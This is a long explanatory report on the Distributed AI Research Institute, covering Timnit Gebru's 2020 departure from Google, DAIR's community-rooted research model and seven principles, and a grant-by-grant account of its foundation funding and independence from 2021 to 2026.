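# The founding grants for Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), 2021

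## Why did Timnit Gebru set up her own research institute, and how was it meant to work?

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is a nonprofit that studies the harms of artificial intelligence and works on alternatives to large technology companies' systems. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru opened it on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after she lost her job at Google, with about $3.7 million from American foundations. She announced it in DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) as an independent and "community-rooted" institute that would counter Big Tech's influence over the field. DAIR uses "community-rooted" to describe research that members of the affected community lead or help carry out.

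Gebru grew up in Ethiopia, the daughter of Eritrean parents, and came to Massachusetts as a refugee after war broke out between the two countries, according to TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn't Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems*. She earned a doctorate at Stanford and then worked at Microsoft, where she and Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab wrote "Gender Shades" (2018), which tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software was almost always right about white men but wrong about dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time. IBM and Microsoft, whose products had done badly, updated their data. Gebru also cofounded Black in AI, a nonprofit that supports Black researchers in the field. In 2018 she joined Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led a team called Ethical AI, which had grown to about 12 people by the end of 2020.

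### The paper and the exit

Colleagues at Google had been asking Gebru about the ethics of large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce and process language. She decided to answer with a paper. Her coauthors were Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and five others, four of them at Google. Bender's lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), credit all seven. The published paper lists only four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

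*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether language models could be too big. It cited an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. It also pointed out that people in the Maldives or Sudan would suffer early from a warmer climate, yet nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The paper had concerns about training data too. OpenAI had gathered the text for its GPT-2 model by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Datasets of this kind had also grown too large for anyone to document after the fact. The "parrots" of the title refer to the paper's claim that the models of the day handled the form of language without access to its meaning. Readers would therefore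 see meaning in the output that was not there, and researchers might mistake high test scores for progress toward understanding. The paper recommended that developers first weigh environmental impact and financial cost, and collect only as much data as they could document.

Google reviews its employees' papers before they go to a conference, and the dispute began with that review. By Gebru's account, she had told the public-relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, sent the draft to more than 30 researchers, and in two months heard nothing from the policy staff except requests for updates. About a week before Thanksgiving, a vice president, Megan Kacholia, told her at a hastily called meeting to retract the paper by 27 November. Gebru's manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but nobody would tell her who had written them. Gebru told MIT Technology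 Review (2020) that she sent back a six-page reply, and that Kacholia answered by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the Google authors' names.

Gebru then offered to take the names off the paper if Google told her what the objections were and who had raised them. Otherwise, she would leave after settling matters with her team. She also emailed an internal list for women and their allies, advising colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents changed nothing. On 2 December Google rejected her terms and ended her employment immediately, saying her email to the list was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

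Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. They disagree more about what to call her departure than about what happened. She had set conditions for staying and offered to leave at a later date if Google did not meet them. Google rejected the conditions and set its own date.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, explained the company's objections to the paper in an email to staff, which appears in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that its authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, when Google asks for two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. That is hard to reconcile with Gebru's two months of waiting, unless she and Dean were counting from different events. Dean also wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", namely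 newer work on making large models more efficient and on reducing their bias. The published version does discuss compressed models and methods for measuring and cutting energy use, but Gebru had planned to revise the draft before release, so it may not match what Google's reviewers read. Gebru complained that Google had ordered her to retract the paper, when a reviewer who finds a citation missing normally asks for it to be added.

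By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition against the dismissal. Two months later Google fired Mitchell as well. Dean later apologized to staff for how he had handled Gebru's exit, according to an internal email described by NDTV. The company also announced changes to its diversity and staffing policies.

### The argument about money

Gebru had practical reasons to look outside the large technology companies. She told the Associated Press, in *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022), that she expected many of them to blacklist her and that she no longer wanted to work at the others. Her public argument for starting an institute, though, was about how AI research is funded rather than her dispute with one employer.

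DAIR starts from the idea that whoever pays for research picks the questions. In a 2021 opinion article for the Guardian, which she recalled in a letter for DAIR's second anniversary, Gebru called for funding outside the race to kill people more efficiently or enrich a handful of corporations. At the launch, in Bloomberg's *Timnit Gebru's New Research Group Wants to Free AI*, she used nearly the same words to describe the "two fundamental goals" behind all funding of AI research. Her example of the military goal was the self-driving car, which goes back to a search for autonomous weapons by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Companies then developed the technology for profit, and people asked about its social value last. "Let's not build a tank in the first place," she said in a lecture reported in Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022).

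Alex Hanna, a sociologist who left Google to become DAIR's director of research, made the point about companies more mildly. She said in AlgorithmWatch's *Rethinking AI As Community Work* (2022) that Google, Microsoft and Facebook pay for research that fits their business models, both in their own laboratories and through grants to universities and nonprofits. She added that they rarely fund work against their interests, and only on a small scale when they do.

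A company that pays for research can hold back a result it dislikes. Gebru said Google had weakened her team's findings before 2020, usually by contesting the wording, and that she had expected it to do the same to the language-model paper.

Gebru did not think a university would let her do the work she wanted to do. Researchers move back and forth between universities and companies, attend the same conferences and depend on some of the same money. The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru's new lab challenge big tech's control over AI research?* (2021) reports that she told a summit organized by the group Women in AI Ethics that elite academic institutions were so "intertwined" with the companies that their incentives did not allow such work. Academic careers also reward a fast and steady supply of papers, and a researcher who spends two years earning the trust of a refugee community has little to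 show a hiring committee after the first. So research on harms needed a third source of money. "We need to have more choices than just DARPA versus corporations," Gebru had said within two weeks of leaving Google.

Companies do let some unwelcome research through. "Gender Shades" exposed a fault in Microsoft's own product, and Gebru wrote it while Microsoft employed her. Dean's email also mentions dozens of papers by Gebru and her Google colleagues that had passed review. The events of 2020 support only the narrower claim that the company decides case by case and researchers cannot know beforehand what it will allow. This worries people most when the subject is close to the core of the business, as language models already were to Google's search engine. Gebru did not conclude that companies should employ no ethics researchers. She wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and outside oversight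 of the companies, as well as independent institutes. Her view of funding has not changed since. In July 2026, in Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru*, she again named separating research incentives from corporations and the military as the first thing American science should change.

### A laboratory spread across its communities

Gebru settled on the word "distributed" in the institute's name first. Researchers would not have to move to Silicon Valley to work at DAIR, but would stay where they lived and study what affected people there. The first fellow, Raesetje Sefala, who grew up in a South African township, could use satellite images to study segregation in her own country. A company laboratory would more likely have looked for a method to apply everywhere. By December 2023, the team came from and worked in 14 countries. Gebru had an intellectual reason for distributing the researchers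 as well as a social one. She distrusts machine learning researchers' habit of asking first whether a method generalizes, because she thinks the resulting methods don't work well for any particular group of people.

DAIR was meant to treat publishing papers as a means to other goals. "If your goal is to publish another paper," Gebru said in *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, in Communications of the ACM, "that's not really going to be conducive to ethical research." Hanna gave the example of a social media project in which one of the aims was to reduce harassment of a specific group of people. That standard is harder to meet than a count of papers, and harder for an outsider to verify.

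Gebru also wanted to change who gets paid and credited for research. Meron Estifanos had spent her career defending refugees in the Sinai. She had no technical training in AI, but she knew firsthand how governments and others use social media to watch and harass people. Gebru said that a researcher would ordinarily interview someone like Estifanos, publish the findings and get the credit. DAIR made Estifanos a research fellow, paid her a salary and put her name on the work.

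Gebru planned to hire five researchers in the first year and to grow "very slowly and conservatively", partly because she worried about relying on grants that might end. She also wanted the daily work to be slower. She described AI research as a field of constant deadlines and stress, and wanted staff to be able to pursue questions with no immediate benefit and to stay healthy. Two advisers joined her at the start: Safiya Umoja Noble, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and author of the book *Algorithms of Oppression*, and Ciira wa Maina, a Kenyan scientist who cofounded the Data Science Africa workshop.

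DAIR differs most from a company laboratory in what its researchers may conclude. A product team can recommend making a product safer, but it has trouble recommending against building it. Gebru told the Associated Press that DAIR's researchers could look at a proposed system and conclude, "this should not be built". In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Hanna and Dylan Baker, an engineer who also came from Google, argued that funders should likewise ask, before paying for a project, whether AI needs to be part of the solution at all or whether a cheaper and simpler tool would do. DAIR is not against AI as such, and the South African project depends on it.

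### Seven principles

DAIR later wrote its approach down as seven principles. Baker and Wee (2024), in *Research Philosophy Zine*, presented them as an illustrated booklet, and its text, DAIR's *Towards truly community-centered research*, frames each principle as a set of questions that researchers put to themselves:

- Community. People who have lived with a technology's harms should drive the research. Researchers ask who regards them as insiders and who as outsiders, and whether anyone could use the relationship against their collaborators.
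- Trust and time. The relationship should outlast any single project or publication. Researchers ask whether the community can shape the study and use what comes out of it.
- Knowledge production. An organizer's living room can be as good a place for research as a university laboratory. Researchers ask whose expertise they trust and whom they cite.
- Redistribution. Taking part in research is labor. Researchers ask whether collaborators get the same money, credit and opportunities as they do, and where the project's funds come from and end up.
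- Accountability. Researchers ask who can hold them to their stated aims, who receives the results first, and whether the public can get at them.
- Interrogating power. Researchers should study the people who make decisions about AI as well as those who live with the decisions. They ask whose power their work questions and whose it makes legitimate.
- Imagination. Researchers ask what they are assuming about the future, and whether they have left themselves room to picture a different one.

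The booklet calls these questions a provocation and says they will keep changing. This makes them easy to adopt, but it also makes it hard to tell when a project has fallen short. The questions about redistribution and accountability are the exceptions, because an outsider can find out who is listed as an author, whether participants were paid and whether the results are free to read.

### A borrowed legal home and two kinds of grant

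American foundations give mostly to registered charities, so a new group without charitable status cannot easily take their money. DAIR therefore used a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives grants on a project's behalf, takes legal responsibility for the money, keeps the accounts and pays the bills, usually for a percentage. Its sponsor was the nonprofit Code for Science and Society (CS&S), which called itself DAIR's "organizational home" in *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S*. This arrangement meant Gebru could start hiring without first setting up a finance office. It also makes the money harder to trace, because a foundation's records may show the sponsor's name on a grant meant for DAIR. The plan from the start was for DAIR to become a nonprofit itself, as Monitaur noted in a summary of Wired's launch report. By 2025, the MacArthur Foundation's grant record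 *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* listed the institute itself, in Oakland, California, as the grantee.

Gebru's model relies heavily on general support, also called core, flexible or unrestricted support, which the recipient may spend on any part of its work, including salaries, rent and projects that fail. A project grant, by contrast, pays for one agreed piece of work. If a foundation funds a two-year study of content moderators, the institute owes it that study, even if a better question turns up in the third month. General support can pay salaries between projects, which slow work requires, and researchers can more freely conclude that nobody should build a system if no funder is waiting for it. Gebru told Communications of the ACM that most of DAIR's early grants were unrestricted, and that funders had given them on the strength of its vision.

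That freedom makes the results harder to attribute to a particular funder. A foundation that gives general support, rather than paying for a single study, has funded a share of everything the institute did in those years, and financial records can't show which papers would not exist without its grant.

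## Who gave the $3.7 million, and what did they want it to do?

Five American foundations paid for DAIR's launch. In its press release of 2 December 2021, DAIR named four of them (the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations) and gave no total. The Washington Post's *Google fired its star AI researcher one year ago* (2021), published the same day, put the total at $3.7 million and added the fifth funder, the Rockefeller Foundation.

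The Post was right about Rockefeller, which announced its grant almost four months later, on 28 March 2022, in *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022). Presumably Rockefeller had agreed to the grant by December but was not ready to publicize it. The Post did not explain where the $3.7 million figure came from, so the best way to check it is to add up the grants the foundations have recorded.

### Adding up the grants

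The Ford Foundation approved $1,000,000 in October 2021, two months before DAIR's launch, according to its *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*. The MacArthur Foundation also gave $1,000,000 that year, which its *Code for Science and Society* describes as flexible support for all of DAIR's operations. Both foundations filed their grants under the name of DAIR's fiscal sponsor, Code for Science and Society. The Rockefeller Foundation announced "nearly $200,000" and describes the grant in its records as a contribution to the costs of developing a new research center.

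| Funder | Amount | Approved | Term | Type | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | $1,000,000 | October 2021 | October 2021 to March 2024 | Core support, labeled "Social Bond" | Interdisciplinary AI research by and for marginalized communities |
| MacArthur Foundation | $1,000,000 | 2021 | Two years | Flexible support | AI research for marginalized communities worldwide, with a focus on Black people |
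| The Rockefeller Foundation | Nearly $200,000 | Announced March 2022 | Not stated | Costs of developing the center | Using AI for the benefit of marginalized communities |
| Kapor Center | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Scholarship and advocacy on algorithmic bias (launch statement) |
| Open Society Foundations | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Accountability and fairness in future AI projects (launch statement) |

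Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller together gave about $2.2 million. If the Post's total is correct, Kapor and Open Society gave the remaining $1.5 million or so, but the available records do not show how much each gave.

Tax filings give a little information about Kapor's funding for DAIR. American private foundations must list the grants they have paid in a yearly return, Form 990-PF, and the Kapor Center files as the Mitchell Kapor Foundation. GrantExec's *Mitchell Kapor Foundation*, a database page about the foundation's giving, shows a payment of $333,333 to Code for Science and Society for DAIR. GrantExec dates the payment to 2023, but Granted AI's *Mitchell Kapor Foundation* dates it to 2022, and the total assets GrantExec lists for 2023, $150,426,845, match the figure for fiscal 2022 in ProPublica's *Mitchell Kapor Foundation*. This was a large grant for Kapor, the seventh largest of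 54 that year, when the median was $35,000.

Kapor paid Code for Science and Society another $983,333 in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Mitchell Kapor Foundation*. This covered DAIR, a fellowship program at the Algorithmic Justice League (another of the sponsor's projects) and other organizations that Kapor did not name, but the entry doesn't break down the amount. The $333,333 looks like one installment of a larger pledge, since it is a third of a million dollars, but none of these databases gives a total or a term. Kapor may also have paid something in 2021. The Kapor Center's *2021 An Impactful Year* (2023) reports more than $2 million in 2021 for groups protecting marginalized communities from the harms of technology, but doesn't mention DAIR.

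Open Society's share is harder to trace because the organization makes grants through more than one legal entity. One of them, the Open Society Institute, listed its American grantees by city in its 2021 tax return, *Return of Private Foundation*. The only entry for Portland, Oregon, where Code for Science and Society has its office, is $400,000 for an unrelated group called Zebras Unite, so the DAIR money probably came from another entity or in another year. A second entity, the Foundation to Promote Open Society, spent $678 million on charitable purposes in 2021, but ProPublica's *Foundation To Promote Open Society* gives only yearly totals, which don't show whether any of that money went to DAIR.

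One second-hand figure comes from InfluenceWatch's *Code for Science and Society*, a profile that cites Open Society's grants database and counts $1,250,000 in Open Society grants to the sponsor since 2021. The sponsor houses many projects, so this total can't simply be credited to DAIR. InfluenceWatch appears to be wrong about MacArthur's grants. It reports $1,250,000 for DAIR in 2023, but MacArthur's own page lists $1,000,000 in 2021 and $450,000 in 2023.

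If Kapor's payment of $333,333 was part of its launch grant, Open Society gave at most about $1.2 million. In that case, DAIR did not yet have all of the $3.7 million when it opened, although the Post wrote that it had "received" the money. Spread evenly over their terms, Ford's grant comes to about $400,000 a year and MacArthur's to about $500,000. That is a modest budget for five researchers, so the smaller contributions mattered.

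### Ford's social bond

Ford labels its $1,000,000 grant to DAIR "Social Bond", although it classifies most of its grants to organizations in this field as "Regular". A social bond is a loan from investors to a borrower who promises to spend the money on social purposes. In June 2020 Ford sold $1 billion of these bonds so that it could give more during the pandemic. Ford does not explain the label in its record of the grant, but it probably means that DAIR's money came from these bonds.

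The investors would have had no claim on DAIR or say in its research, because they lent to Ford, which has to repay them whatever its grantees do. The label matters more for what DAIR could expect afterward. The bond money was a temporary addition to Ford's budget, so a grantee could not assume that Ford would find the same amount again when it ran out. Ford did so for DAIR in 2023, with a grant it classified as "Regular".

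### What the funders said they wanted

The heads of the four foundations named in DAIR's press release each gave a statement for it. Zia Khan, Rockefeller's senior vice president for innovation, gave his with the March announcement. All five worried that AI would be unfair to people with little power over it, but had different ideas of what a research institute could do about that.

Ford and MacArthur came closest to Gebru's argument about money. Darren Walker, Ford's president, called the work of independent researchers "pivotal". John Palfrey of MacArthur went further and asked for public interest research "free from corporate constraints". Allison Scott of the Kapor Center, Mark Malloch-Brown of Open Society and Khan did not mention independence from companies. DAIR's press release argued for independent research on behalf of all the funders, which makes them look more united on the point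 than they do in their own statements.

Ford and the other funders had spent years building up what they call public interest technology, a field that aims to make technology serve the public rather than profit. Walker expected DAIR to advance that field and to give priority to the communities that AI affects around the world. In its launch notice, the MacArthur Foundation also hoped that DAIR would bring more public interest technologists together. On this view, the institute would be useful even if a particular study failed, because it would employ and train people outside the companies.

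Walker and Palfrey both wanted to involve people whom the field had left out. Walker spoke of the "voices" of affected communities, and Palfrey spoke of the "expertise" of people historically excluded from AI. Palfrey's word is closer to how DAIR works, because an expert takes part in the research, whereas a community can voice its concerns without deciding what anyone studies.

MacArthur was more specific in its grant record than in Palfrey's statement. The record describes research for marginalized communities everywhere, "with a focus on the needs of Black people", and mentions Black people again when describing what DAIR would build and whom its findings should reach. Ford's stated purpose is broader, referring only to marginalized communities, and Ford lists Africa, the United States and the whole world as the places that would benefit. MacArthur also expected DAIR to build AI that helps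 marginalized communities and to develop ways of examining AI to find and reduce its harms. It wanted advocates and community groups to be able to use the results.

Scott wanted research that people could use in campaigns. She listed areas where biased algorithms hurt communities of color (employment, policing, housing, health and civic participation) and said that Kapor had long seen "action-oriented research" as a way to drive advocacy. Kapor's other spending fits this. It started an initiative on racial justice and technology policy in 2021, and in 2022 it gave $500,000 each to Brandeis University, for a program on that subject, and the University of California, Los Angeles, for a race and digital justice initiative. It gave another $300,000 to a coalition against online disinformation aimed at communities of color. Next to these grants, DAIR looks like the technical research arm of a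 policy campaign, though Gebru had not described it that way.

Kapor was also the founding funder with the closest visible ties to the industry. Its investment arm, Kapor Capital, put more than $21 million into technology companies in 2021. SMASH, a summer science program for students in the same family of organizations, had Meta as a partner and had just begun its largest long-term partnership yet, with the military contractor Raytheon. Gebru had set out to avoid corporate and military money. There is no sign that money from either partner reached DAIR, and the partnerships supported student education rather than research contracts. Still, they show how hard it is to find American funding for technology work that has no connection to corporate or military money. Gebru seems to have known this. She told the Post that independent institutes also depend on their funders and that "Big Tech billionaires"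 were now in philanthropy too, though she exempted DAIR's own funders from this concern. She hoped that DAIR could eventually earn some of its income by advising organizations on ethical AI.

Malloch-Brown's statement is the most general of the five and does not mention Gebru, DAIR or any particular community. He wanted developers to build accountability and fairness into AI projects from the start, and he wanted the tools and knowledge to "verify" that AI serves the public interest. That sounds more like auditing than community research. A regulator or a newspaper could do much of it once someone had worked out what to check.

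Rockefeller was the most interested in useful applications. Its grant record describes a center for "leveraging AI for the benefit of marginalized communities" and doesn't mention harm. Khan did mention harm, but he began with the "startling advances" that AI makes possible and ended by hoping for data-driven solutions to bias. Rockefeller expected its grants to DAIR and to Gebru's earlier nonprofit, Black in AI, to help diverse groups re-examine data for bias and to help data scientists in underserved communities build fairer datasets. It also hoped to encourage entrepreneurship, which is part of Black in AI's program but not DAIR's. It did not say which grant was meant to achieve which goal. Rockefeller had also helped pay for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, to which it traces the term "artificial intelligence".

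The five officials talked about making AI fairer, more accountable or more useful. None raised the possibility, important to Gebru, that a system should not be built at all. Their views were still closer to hers than this suggests, because she said in the press release that AI's harms were preventable and that it could be put to work for people. Ford's and MacArthur's grants were for general support, so they did not oblige DAIR to improve anyone's system. Rockefeller's wording was more restrictive, because it described using AI for people's benefit. A center funded on those terms could still have concluded that a particular use was a bad idea, but it would have had to explain why if it never found a good one.

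### Earlier ties and private reasons

DAIR said in its press release that the four funders had long supported people and organizations in public interest technology, "including Gebru". Ford had given Black in AI $250,000 in April 2021, according to the Ford Foundation's *General support to improve and strengthen Black representation in artificial intelligence*. That was four months after Gebru lost her job at Google and six months before Ford approved the DAIR grant. Ford added $200,000 in February 2023. Rockefeller announced a $300,000 grant to Black in AI together with its smaller grant to DAIR. Black in AI was the older organization and by then had 5,000 members in more than 50 countries.

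These ties probably made the launch grants easier to approve. Ford committed $1,000,000 to DAIR before the institute had opened, so Gebru's record was most of what a foundation could judge. But a grant to Black in AI shows only that Ford knew an organization she had helped to start, not that its staff had already planned to support her next one.

The statements are weak evidence of why each foundation gave money, because officials announcing a grant rarely discuss their doubts. Khan's statement described marginalized groups as people who often face "disproportionate consequences from AI systems but have less influence in its development". The Post had used the same words in the opening sentence of its article on DAIR's launch, almost four months earlier. Whoever drafted the statement evidently took Rockefeller's account of the problem from the newspaper, or both took it from the same unpublished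 material. The purposes in the grant records deserve more weight, because they describe the work that a foundation agreed to fund.

The deliberations behind the grants are not public. DAIR's proposals, the staff's recommendations and any reporting conditions would show what the funders expected, whether they asked for particular results, and whether the foundations coordinated. Ford and MacArthur each gave $1,000,000 in the same year, to the same sponsor, for a project that had not yet opened. They may have agreed on the amount, or Gebru may have asked both for the same round number.

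## Who has paid for the institute since, and how independent is it?

Ford and MacArthur, which gave more than half of the launch money, have provided most of DAIR's known funding since. Their grants from 2023 onward, plus one from a pooled fund they both helped start, total $4.1 million, slightly more than the institute had at its launch.

### The later grants

In 2023 the Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation again funded DAIR through Code for Science and Society. In 2025 they began to fund it directly. Ford gives no purpose in its record of the direct grant beyond the title, *General Support*, and MacArthur calls its own grant "general operating support".

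| Funder | Amount | Approved | Term | Paid to | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | $1,100,000 | August 2023 | October 2023 to September 2025 | Code for Science and Society | Core support |
| MacArthur Foundation | $450,000 | 2023 | 11 months | Code for Science and Society | Flexible support |
| Ford Foundation | $1,250,000 | April 2025 | January 2025 to September 2026 | DAIR | General support |
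| MacArthur Foundation | $800,000 | 2025 | 1 year 10 months | DAIR | General support |
| Humanity AI | $500,000 | Announced May 2026 | Not stated | DAIR | Connecting community-driven researchers |

Humanity AI is a group of ten foundations that pledged $500 million over five years to give the public more say in how AI develops. Each foundation makes its own grants toward that goal. There is also a pooled fund of money from several foundations, which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages, according to the MacArthur Foundation. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the pooled fund's first round, which included DAIR's grant. Ten organizations received $500,000 each. DAIR's share is meant "to connect community-driven researchers to build grassroots knowledge and power", the narrowest description of any of the later grants. Another $500,000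 went to the Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and campaigners that large technology companies founded, so the fund evidently does not share DAIR's wish to keep companies at a distance.

Ford's 2025 grant began nine months before its 2023 grant was due to end. DAIR was leaving its fiscal sponsor around then, so Ford could have canceled the rest of the old grant and reissued the money to the new organization. Ford's records show no sign of this and still list the 2023 grant at the full $1,100,000. The 2023 grant had itself overlapped with the launch grant by six months. If Ford did reissue the last nine months of funding, and DAIR was spending the money evenly, about $410,000 of the 2025 grant was not new. The later grants would then total about $3.7 million, the same as the launch sum.

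A replacement is more likely in MacArthur's case. Its two later grants add up to exactly $1,250,000, the amount that InfluenceWatch reported as MacArthur's support for DAIR in 2023. The first was for 11 months, an odd length for a grant, and the second was for 22, so together they cover almost three years. MacArthur may have approved $1,250,000 in 2023, paid the first part through the sponsor, and moved the rest to DAIR once DAIR could receive it. InfluenceWatch's figure would then have been right at the time. MacArthur's total is the same either way, but if it approved all the money in 2023, the 2025 grant is weaker evidence of its attitude to DAIR after late 2023, when DAIR took its most contested public position.

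MacArthur also changed its description of the institute. In 2021 it stressed the needs of Black people and expected DAIR to build AI that helped them. Its 2023 and 2025 descriptions begin with the belief that "AI is not inevitable" and its harms are preventable, which is how DAIR introduces itself on its website. None of the officials who praised DAIR at its launch had gone as far as saying that AI was not inevitable. The descriptions then list three areas of work: data that marginalized groups can use to argue for change, ways of doing research without exploiting people, and alternative technological futures. Gebru used the same three headings in her letter for DAIR's second anniversary. MacArthur seems to have taken its account of the work from the people it was funding, as one would hope with general support.

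### A nonprofit of its own

DAIR was a separate nonprofit by the end of 2024. Siviq, a database that draws on American tax filings, shows that the institute has its own tax number and filed a 2024 Form 990, the yearly return of a tax-exempt organization. The return lists Gebru as president and executive director, with pay of $3,749. Code for Science and Society had paid her $183,311 in 2023, so this is about a week's salary. DAIR therefore probably took over its own payroll in the last days of 2024, just before the term of Ford's direct grant began. It must have incorporated earlier, but the date is unclear.

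Siviq lists officers' earnings but not the institute's income, spending or number of employees. The 2024 return would be a poor guide to these anyway if DAIR employed its director for only a week of that year. Before that, DAIR's money passed through the accounts of a sponsor with many other projects. The grants give a rough idea of the budget. Spread evenly over their terms, Ford's 2025 grant is worth about $714,000 a year and MacArthur's about $436,000, or $1.15 million together. Ford's annual support has risen with each grant, from about $400,000 at the launch to $550,000 in 2023, while MacArthur's has fallen slightly from its original $500,000.

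In March 2026 the institute advertised for a full-time communications lead at $125,000 to $135,000 a year (DAIR, *Communications Lead*, 2026). At that salary, plus taxes and benefits, $1.15 million would cover about seven people and leave nothing for travel, computing or paying research participants. The DAIR team page has 24 profiles, but these include students, outside collaborators and the two advisers. Some fellows also work elsewhere. Milagros Miceli, who studies the people who label data, leads a research group at the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, and Asmelash Teka Hadgu, a part-time fellow, cofounded the translation company Lesan.

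Once DAIR became independent of its sponsor, it had to do the administrative work the sponsor had done. Its operations lead, Mike Medow, had experience doing this work for other groups. He had spent 16 years at Allied Media Projects, which he helped turn into a nationally known fiscal sponsor, and had later been finance director of another fiscal sponsor.

### Smaller and less visible sources

Kapor kept supporting DAIR after the launch. When ten foundations joined Vice President Kamala Harris to announce $200 million for AI in the public interest, the Kapor Foundation listed DAIR first among its partners but gave no amount. Some of the $983,333 that Kapor paid DAIR's sponsor in 2023 was also for DAIR, and may have been the rest of the launch pledge.

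DAIR also asks the public for donations. Its *How we are supported* names the five launch funders and gives a contact for larger gifts, but does not say how much individuals have given. Outside fellowships have also helped. Adrienne Williams, a former Amazon delivery driver who became a DAIR researcher, won a Just Tech Fellowship to study how Amazon withholds wages. She also held an opinion-writing fellowship that the OpEd Project ran in partnership with MacArthur. Some of the support for individual researchers can therefore be traced to the same foundations that funded DAIR's launch.

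### Can a foundation's grantee be independent?

No grant that can be traced to DAIR came from a technology company or the military, so in that sense Gebru has the independence she wanted. It is harder to say whether DAIR is independent of the funders it does have.

The Ford Foundation's money came from a fortune made in cars, MacArthur's from insurance and Kapor's from software. The Humanity AI partners include the Omidyar Network, built on eBay money, and the Packard Foundation, built on Hewlett-Packard's. Ford's endowment is now $16 billion, and any endowment of that size with a conventional mix of investments would hold shares in the companies DAIR criticizes. Ford's largest grant to DAIR is less than 0.01% of Ford's endowment, but it is the largest known item in DAIR's budget. A foundation that falls out with a grantee can let the grant run out without having to censor the grantee's work.

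Gebru has raised the problem of depending on funders herself, and more sharply over time. In 2021 she asked The Washington Post to imagine that she had antagonized a funder, adding "not these, but others". A year later, an interviewer for Communications of the ACM asked how DAIR could be free of technology companies when their executives support or even lead most philanthropic organizations. Gebru did not dispute the premise, but answered that most of DAIR's grants were unrestricted. She didn't know how long this would last, and wanted enough sources that losing any one would be "not a big deal". She said her goal was to be "relatively independent" and not to start catering to a particular group of funders.

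In her December 2023 anniversary letter for DAIR, Gebru wrote that she was confident the institute would one day upset someone powerful in what she called the "nonprofit industrial complex", putting everyone's job there at risk, including her own. She asked what would happen if a funder dropped DAIR over a position it had taken, and pointed to *The Revolution Will Not Be Funded*, which describes such cases. The book is a 2007 collection by INCITE!, a network of feminists of color. Its introduction recounts how the Ford Foundation offered the group a grant in 2004 and then withdrew it over a statement supporting the Palestinians, though Gebru did not mention Ford.

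### What protects DAIR

General support protects DAIR while a grant lasts, but it doesn't affect whether Ford renews. Grants last about two years, so DAIR always has a renewal to consider. Researchers could avoid a subject for that reason without anyone asking them to, and outsiders couldn't tell.

Having several funders would help more, but DAIR's funding has become less diversified since 2021, as far as the records show. Ford and MacArthur gave about 54% of the launch money and 88% of the later grants, and they helped to set up the fund that gave the other 12%. Kapor's unpublished contributions would lower the 88%, but even if DAIR had received the whole $983,333 from 2023, Ford and MacArthur would still account for about 71%. This does not necessarily mean that any funder withdrew in anger. Rockefeller's money, for instance, was for the costs of developing a new center, which a foundation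 would normally pay only once.

Gebru's third answer was that DAIR would earn its own money. At the launch she had consulting in mind, which was also meant to push the industry toward better practice, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021). In the Communications of the ACM interview, the idea discussed was auditing algorithms. Gebru said DAIR was exploring a few services but had no concrete plans, and first had to work out which of them suited a research institute. She thought such work could also help the research by showing where people were having trouble with AI. In the 2023 letter she hoped to pilot a "revenue diversification strategy" within two years and asked readers for tips.

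Those two years ended in December 2025. No results from a pilot are publicly known, and the traceable funding is still philanthropic. In an undated answer on its website, DAIR says it lacks the "bandwidth" for a request of some kind and is still figuring out whether it can offer services in the future. This is consistent with the plan having made little progress, although DAIR may have small earnings it has not publicized.

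Consulting might not have made DAIR more independent. The organizations most able to pay for advice on ethical AI are those that build or buy AI, so DAIR would have swapped some of its dependence on foundations for dependence on companies. Clients also have an interest in the results of the work they pay for, which is the problem Gebru founded DAIR to escape. Raising money from many small donors would avoid this, but it takes staff, and DAIR was still looking for a communications lead in 2026.

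Gebru has recently pointed to another way to protect the institute's independence, which is to need less money. In her 2026 interview with Scientific American, she praised Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand company that builds tools for reviving languages. The company set up its own small computing cluster instead of renting capacity from Google or Amazon. She said DAIR had tried to adopt some of its practices. Cheap computing would make DAIR less reliant on the companies it studies, but most of the cost of slow research with communities is people's time, which is harder to cut.

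### The test so far

DAIR has taken positions that could have cost it money. In the 2023 letter, Gebru called the war in Gaza a "US-funded and enabled genocide" and wrote that DAIR had been one of the first institutes to issue a statement about it. DAIR also cohosted an online event in support of No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign started by Google and Amazon employees. It helped draft a letter on the subject that more than 600 people in the responsible AI field signed.

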